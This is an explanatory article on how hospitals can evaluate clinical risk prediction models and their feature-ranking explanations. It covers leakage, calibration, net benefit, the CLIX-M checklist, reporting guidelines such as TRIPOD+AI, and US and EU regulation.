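The developer has to show that staff could have seen every input at the moment of prediction. One question for judging prediction studies in *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is whether the predictors were available when the model was meant to be used. The Bucharest sepsis model fails on this question because it uses averages over the whole stay.

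Finding subtler leaks takes someone who knows the record system. A nurse may draw blood at 8:00 and the result may appear at 9:30. If the database stores only the time of the sample, a model tested on old records can use the result at 8:15, which no live system could do. Hospital coders usually assign billing diagnoses after discharge, so a readmission model that counts diagnoses, as Adisa's does, may not have the final count when the patient leaves.

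Information can also leak between the training data and the test data. TRIPOD+AI is a guideline on what researchers should report about a prediction model. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) requires developers to confirm that no patient's records appear in both sets and that they filled in missing values separately for each set. Keeping each patient in one set matters a lot for hourly ward data, because a ten-day stay contributes 240 rows and a random split of the rows puts neighboring hours in both sets. The model can then learn that an 81-year-old with a creatinine of 2.3 died, and score well by matching that patient's row from an hour later.

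### Another place and a later year

Moons and colleagues distinguish between testing a model on the patients it was built from, on held-out or resampled patients from the same data, and on patients who played no part in its development. Only the last is external validation. In the main *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024), Collins, Moons and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model". Any single test covers one group of patients in one period, and the next hospital may differ.

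A hospital therefore has to run its own test, preferably on its most recent patients. It can do this without risk by having the model score live patients for some months without showing the results to anyone on the ward. Live scoring also reveals late or missing inputs that a test on old records hides. A useful first step is to compare the hospital's patients with the developer's, and the six-site kidney injury study suggests comparing them on the top-ranked features.

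When a model updates its scores, its measured performance depends on whether it is evaluated per patient or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that many researchers evaluate such models per patient, for example by using each patient's highest score. A patient who stays ten days then has ten times as many chances to cross the threshold as one who stays a day. Ward staff see each score separately, and each is right or wrong at that hour. A hospital should ask for both per-patient and per-prediction results.

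### Calibration and subgroups

Under the expanded checklist, a validation must report at least discrimination and a calibration plot. A model with a good AUROC will still mislead staff if it is miscalibrated at the risk levels where they make decisions.

A common way of handling rare outcomes damages calibration. Suppose 8 percent of patients have the event, and the developers discard enough of the others to make the two groups equal. A patient whose real risk is 8 percent then gets a prediction of 50 percent. The developers can correct this by multiplying the predicted odds by 0.08/0.92, which turns a prediction of 80 percent into one of 26 percent. Without this correction, a chart explaining the 80 percent prediction in percentage points would show the features raising the risk by 30 points, from 50 to 80, when the real change is 18 points, from 8 to 26.

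According to the expanded checklist, such corrections produce estimates that are too high. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, say the same technique improved calibration in their example, a model of *E. coli* infection in intensive care. That could happen if the developers recalibrated afterward, but a hospital should check the calibration plot rather than trust the claim.

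Good calibration overall can hide errors in smaller groups. For example, a model might predict an average risk of 10 percent for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the event. The real rate could be 18 percent among the 200 patients who speak a different language from most of the staff, and 8 percent among the other 800. If the average prediction is 10 percent in both groups, the errors cancel out in the total. A feature ranking cannot reveal the problem if language is not an input, because its importance is then zero.

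TRIPOD+AI recommends reporting performance for key subgroups with confidence intervals. The intervals are wide for small subgroups. If 25 of 100 flagged patients in a subgroup have the event, the 95 percent interval for that proportion runs from about 17 to 34 percent.

### Net benefit

Calibration and AUROC don't show whether acting on the model is better than ignoring it. Net benefit does, by putting true and false alarms on one scale:

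$$\text{Net benefit}=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

$TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false alarms among $N$ patients, and $p_t$ is the lowest risk at which a clinician would act. A clinician who acts at a 10 percent risk accepts up to nine unnecessary responses for each necessary one, so the harm of a false alarm is weighted at one ninth of the benefit of a true alarm.

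Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and a model raises 60 true and 200 false alarms. At a 10 percent threshold, its net benefit is 0.060 − 0.200 × 1/9 ≈ 0.038, equivalent to 38 true alarms per 1,000 patients with no false ones. Alerting on everyone gives 0.080 − 0.920 × 1/9 ≈ −0.022, which is worse than having no alerts. The table shows the net benefit of the same alarms for clinicians with different thresholds.

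| Policy | Threshold 2% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model's alarms | 0.056 | 0.038 | −0.026 |
| Alert on everyone | 0.061 | −0.022 | −0.314 |
| Alert on nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If missing a patient is so bad that staff would act at a 2 percent risk, they should watch everyone and don't need the model. If the response takes a lot of resources, such as a bed in intensive care, a 30 percent threshold may be reasonable, and the same alarms then do more harm than good. A real model usually raises fewer alarms at a higher threshold, so researchers recalculate the alarms at each threshold and plot the results as a decision curve.

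A set of alarms has a positive net benefit only if the share of true alarms exceeds the threshold. Here 60 of 260 alarms are true, or 23 percent. For CHARTwatch, clinicians set a limit of two false alerts for each true one, which corresponds to a threshold of 33 percent. About one alert in four was true, so the net benefit was slightly negative by that standard. That may be too harsh, because a patient who avoided intensive care thanks to the alert would count as a false alarm.

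Net benefit also doesn't account for alarm fatigue. The formula gives the two-hundredth false alarm the same weight as the first, but by then a nurse may have stopped reading the alerts.

### A good explanation of a weak model

Version 1 of the sepsis model built into Epic's record software was a regression with fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Anyone with the coefficients could have explained each score exactly, without the approximations that neural networks need.

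In an external validation published in 2021, Wong and colleagues found that the model had an AUROC of 0.63. The model's sensitivity was 33 percent, so it missed 67 of every 100 patients with sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 12 percent, so 88 of every 100 alerts were false.

An explanation could not have helped the 67 patients who had no alert. For the 88 false alarms, a faithful explanation would presumably have named a fast pulse or a high temperature. Those signs would have been real and would have affected the score, but the patients did not have sepsis. The alerts had a positive net benefit only for clinicians willing to accept more than seven false alarms for each true one.

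Other external tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model found AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in November 2022, which uses boosted trees trained on each hospital's own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. That is a big improvement, but the model still produced many alerts, and few of them were true. The study recommends that each hospital test the model locally. Local training also means that two hospitals with the same product have different models and probably different feature rankings, so neither can rely on the other's evidence about the model or its rankings.

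A plausible ranking can also distract from poor accuracy. Rotbei, Soler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, used emergency department data from 11 Spanish hospitals to predict whether patients with diabetes had dangerously low or high blood sugar. SHAP and other methods, including a simplified decision tree, all identified age, temperature, kidney failure, platelets and white blood cells as important. Practicing clinicians reviewed the model's logic and found it sensible.

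The models were right 70 to 74 percent of the time, but about 30 percent of the patients had high blood sugar, so a model that always predicted "low" would have been right about 70 percent of the time. Rotbei and colleagues state that their evaluation follows two published checklists, one for prediction models and one for explanations, but they acknowledge that they did not check calibration. The agreement among the explanation methods, and between those methods and clinicians, may be real, but the models being explained were barely more accurate than always predicting "low".

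### Testing the explanation itself

Once the model has passed, the hospital can test whether the explanations describe it accurately. In a deletion test on the hospital's own patients, replacing the values an explanation ranks highest should change the predicted risk more than replacing randomly chosen values. This is a minimal requirement, but some published methods have failed it. The hospital should also confirm that the explanations come from the current version of the model that issues the alerts. If it retrains the model every year, it has to update the explanation software and the software's background patients each time.

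A hospital validation also has to show how stable the feature ranking is, and a rank interval is a simple way to report this. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to get one. The quick way keeps the model fixed and recalculates the global ranking on many resamples of the patients, which shows how far the ranking depends on which patients are in the average. The more thorough way retrains the model with different random seeds and subsamples, and only this shows whether an equally good model would have produced different explanations.

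Suppose a team retrains its sepsis model 20 times, and lactate always ranks first or second while creatinine ranks anywhere from third to eleventh. The team can then display lactate as a top factor with some confidence, but it should not present creatinine as the third most important. It could report creatinine and urea together, or average the rankings over the retrained models. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating SHAP on 1,000 resamples, or with several random seeds, and rejecting models whose top features change rank substantially. They give no figure for "substantially", so a hospital should set its own limit before it sees the results.

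Brankovic and colleagues also suggest that, for tree models, a team can average the feature rankings from the individual trees and use their spread as the interval. That is reasonable for a random forest, where each tree is trained separately to predict the same outcome. In a boosted model, each tree corrects the ones before it, so the spread mostly reflects the trees' different roles and is a poor measure of uncertainty.

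An uncertainty interval for the global feature ranking does not apply to the explanation chart for a single patient. If the software samples background patients at random, the team should also generate the same patient's explanation several times and count how often the top three features change.

If the hospital records something that can serve as an outside reference, such as the alarm triggers in Brisbane, the team can compare the explanations with that reference and with a simple baseline. Clinicians' approval cannot replace a missing reference.

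The last step is a trial with users that compares the score alone with the score plus reasons, and includes patients for whom the score is wrong. Net benefit can measure the result if the analyst counts staff decisions instead of the model's alarms. In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose nurses who see only the score call a doctor for all 60 true alarms and all 200 false ones, while nurses who also see the reasons call for 58 true alarms and 140 false ones. At a 10 percent threshold, the reasons raise the net benefit from 0.038 to 0.042. At a 2 percent threshold, they lower it from 0.056 to 0.055, because the two missed patients outweigh the 60 avoided calls. To judge whether the reasons help in this example, the hospital has to decide how much worse it is to miss a patient than to make an unnecessary call.

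### The CLIX-M checklist

The 14 items of CLIX-M are the most detailed list so far of what researchers should report about an explanation. Brankovic and Cook, who helped develop CLIX-M, also ran the Brisbane alarm comparison. The table describes each item as it applies to a ranking of tabular features.

| Item | What researchers report | Example for a tabular model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | What the explanation is for | Finding faults in the model, or helping a nurse decide whether to call |
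| 2. Domain relevance | Users' ratings, from very irrelevant to very relevant | Oxygen saturation in a ward alarm |
| 3. Reasonableness | Ratings of how well it fits clinical reasoning | High lactate raising the risk of sepsis |
| 4. Actionability | Ratings of whether staff can act on it | Low for length of stay |
| 5. Correctness | The share of explanations that match a known truth | The vital sign that set off the alarm |
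| 6. Confidence | The uncertainty of the explanation | Rank intervals |
| 7. Consistency | Agreement between settings and methods, including direction | Whether two methods agree that age raises the risk |
| 8. Robustness | How the team combined several methods, if it did | A majority vote on the top feature |
| 9. Causal validity | Whether the method can capture causes | SHAP cannot do so on its own |
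| 10. Narrative reasoning | Links to what happened to patients later | How many patients flagged for low blood pressure had sepsis |
| 11. Bias and fairness | How the team used explanations to look for bias | A high rank for race or age |
| 12. Troubleshooting | The main features in right and wrong predictions | Lactate in true and false alarms |
| 13. Interpretation | What the findings mean alongside earlier research | Comparison with rankings from other hospitals |
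| 14. Limitations | The weaknesses of the explanation method | Treating related features as independent |

Users rate items 2 to 4 on four-point scales. Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding up the three ratings, because a feature can be relevant without being something staff can change. They also recommend asking several experts, since clinicians reason differently from one another.

Item 12 may be the most useful for an alert, because a feature that ranks first as often in false alarms as in true ones does not help a nurse tell the two apart. A hospital can check this in its own records before involving clinicians.

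Brankovic and colleagues recommend that a dashboard show only highly relevant, actionable variables and treat length of stay as optional context. This advice needs care, because in their own alarm study SHAP often ranked an administrative feature first. If the dashboard left that feature out, the nurse would see the second-ranked reason presented as the first. A bar labeled "other factors", drawn at its true length, would show the omitted contribution without cluttering the chart.

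The majority vote among explanation methods in item 8 has a similar drawback. SHAP and Integrated Gradients measure different quantities, so a vote between them may be more stable than either method alone, but it has no defined meaning as a description of the model. Item 11 can detect heavy reliance on race, but it would miss the problem in the language example above, which only subgroup results would show.

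The checklist has no item on whether the explanation matches the fitted model. Item 5 compares the explanation with an outside truth, so a faithful explanation of a flawed model would fail it. The checklist also has no item on whether clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than without it. Brankovic and colleagues call their recommendations a "provisional guide". They based the checklist on interviews and earlier research, and they propose turning it into a standard through a Delphi process, in which experts answer repeated surveys until they agree. TRIPOD+AI has already been through a Delphi process, and 200 people responded to the second survey.

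### Tiers of evidence

Mesinovic and Zhu (2026), in *Clinical XAI*, propose three levels of evidence. The minimum is that an explanation agrees with medical knowledge and that experts have reviewed it. The second level is its effect on decisions, measured by accuracy, time and confidence. The highest is its integration into everyday work, measured by staff use and patient outcomes. Of the 97 studies from 2019 to 2024 that they reviewed, only a minority involved clinicians in the validation, and the studies reported rater agreement, calibration and subgroup differences inconsistently.

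The order makes sense as a ranking by cost, since asking two experts is far cheaper than running a trial, but it is less convincing as a ranking by quality. The language model's written reasons, which US clinicians liked best in one preference study, could pass the minimum standard without describing the predicting model at all, and the correct age pattern in the kidney disease simulation could fail it. A hospital would do better to require a faithfulness test before consulting experts.

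A system can also reach the top tier without evidence from the middle one, as the sepsis alerts TREWS and COMPOSER have.

### What the reporting guidelines require

None of the 27 items in TRIPOD+AI, and none of the notes in its expanded checklist, mentions explaining the model's predictions. Zhang and colleagues write that items 12e and 14 "require transparent explanation and fairness evaluation", but the items support only the part about fairness. Item 12e covers the measures and plots that researchers use to evaluate performance (e.g., discrimination, calibration and clinical utility). Item 14 covers approaches to fairness. Zhang and colleagues also cite item 25, on interpretation, which is about interpreting the study's results.

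Under a note on stability in the expanded TRIPOD+AI checklist, researchers who tested whether rebuilding the model changed the chosen predictors or the individual predictions should describe how they did it. TRIPOD+AI is a guide to reporting, and Collins and colleagues state that it is not a tool for judging quality, so a paper can follow it fully and still describe a bad model.

PROBAST+AI, the tool for judging quality, has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it, but none about explanations. The questions cover the timing of predictors, missing data, sample size, leakage and whether the researchers evaluated performance appropriately, for example by calibration, discrimination and net benefit. Moons and colleagues separate the two sets of questions because a sound test can show that a model is poor, while a flawed test can make a good model look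 better than it is.

DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the next stage, when a small number of clinicians first use a system on real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints the list, which includes the intended users, the system's place in the care pathway and its potential effect on patients. DECIDE-AI's expert group discussed items on interpretability and users' trust but left both out because there was no accepted way to measure either.

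A study can therefore satisfy all three guidelines without a feature ranking.

### Rules in the United States and Europe

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device in the US. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A feature ranking such as "lactate, pulse, age" would help to meet this condition but probably would not be enough. In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also recommended a plain description of how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of its clinical validation, none of which the ranking contains.

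The same guidance gave software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device. Yet *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) lists Epic's sepsis model as exempt, with no review before release, and says it gives scores without explanations. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, so a hospital should ask any vendor claiming an exemption which version the claim relies on.

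For software that counts as a device, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance describes transparency and explainability as "important factors", not requirements, according to Hekler and Buettner. FDA authorization is weak evidence that a device is useful, because only 22 of 521 authorized AI devices had been through a randomized trial.

A separate US rule, published in January 2024, covers certified electronic record systems. From January 2025, it required developers of these systems to give users a standard set of facts about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's purpose, uses to avoid, the data behind it and the results of validity and fairness tests. Developers could add a global feature ranking, but it could not replace the test results, and the rule does not require reasons for individual predictions. In December 2025 the federal health IT office proposed dropping these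 requirements. A hospital that wants the information can require it in the purchase contract.

The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It classes most clinical AI as high-risk, and Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks, input data and performance for particular groups of patients. The instructions must also describe any technical means the system has of explaining its output. A vendor could list a SHAP chart there, and the chart might help staff interpret a score, which is the purpose of Article 13, but the vendor would still have to supply the other information.

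Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. It applies to the uses listed in Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients. Many hospital risk models are instead high-risk because they are medical devices, and Article 86 doesn't cover those unless they also perform a listed use.

Where the right applies, the hospital has to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A patient sent home after a low triage score would need to know whether a doctor saw the score, how much it influenced the decision and what else the doctor considered. A feature ranking doesn't include any of this information. Hekler and Buettner add that patients want to know what a prediction means for their health and treatment, not how the software calculated it.

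The Act's original timetable applied the high-risk duties to the listed uses from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so a hospital should check the amended text before planning around either set of dates.
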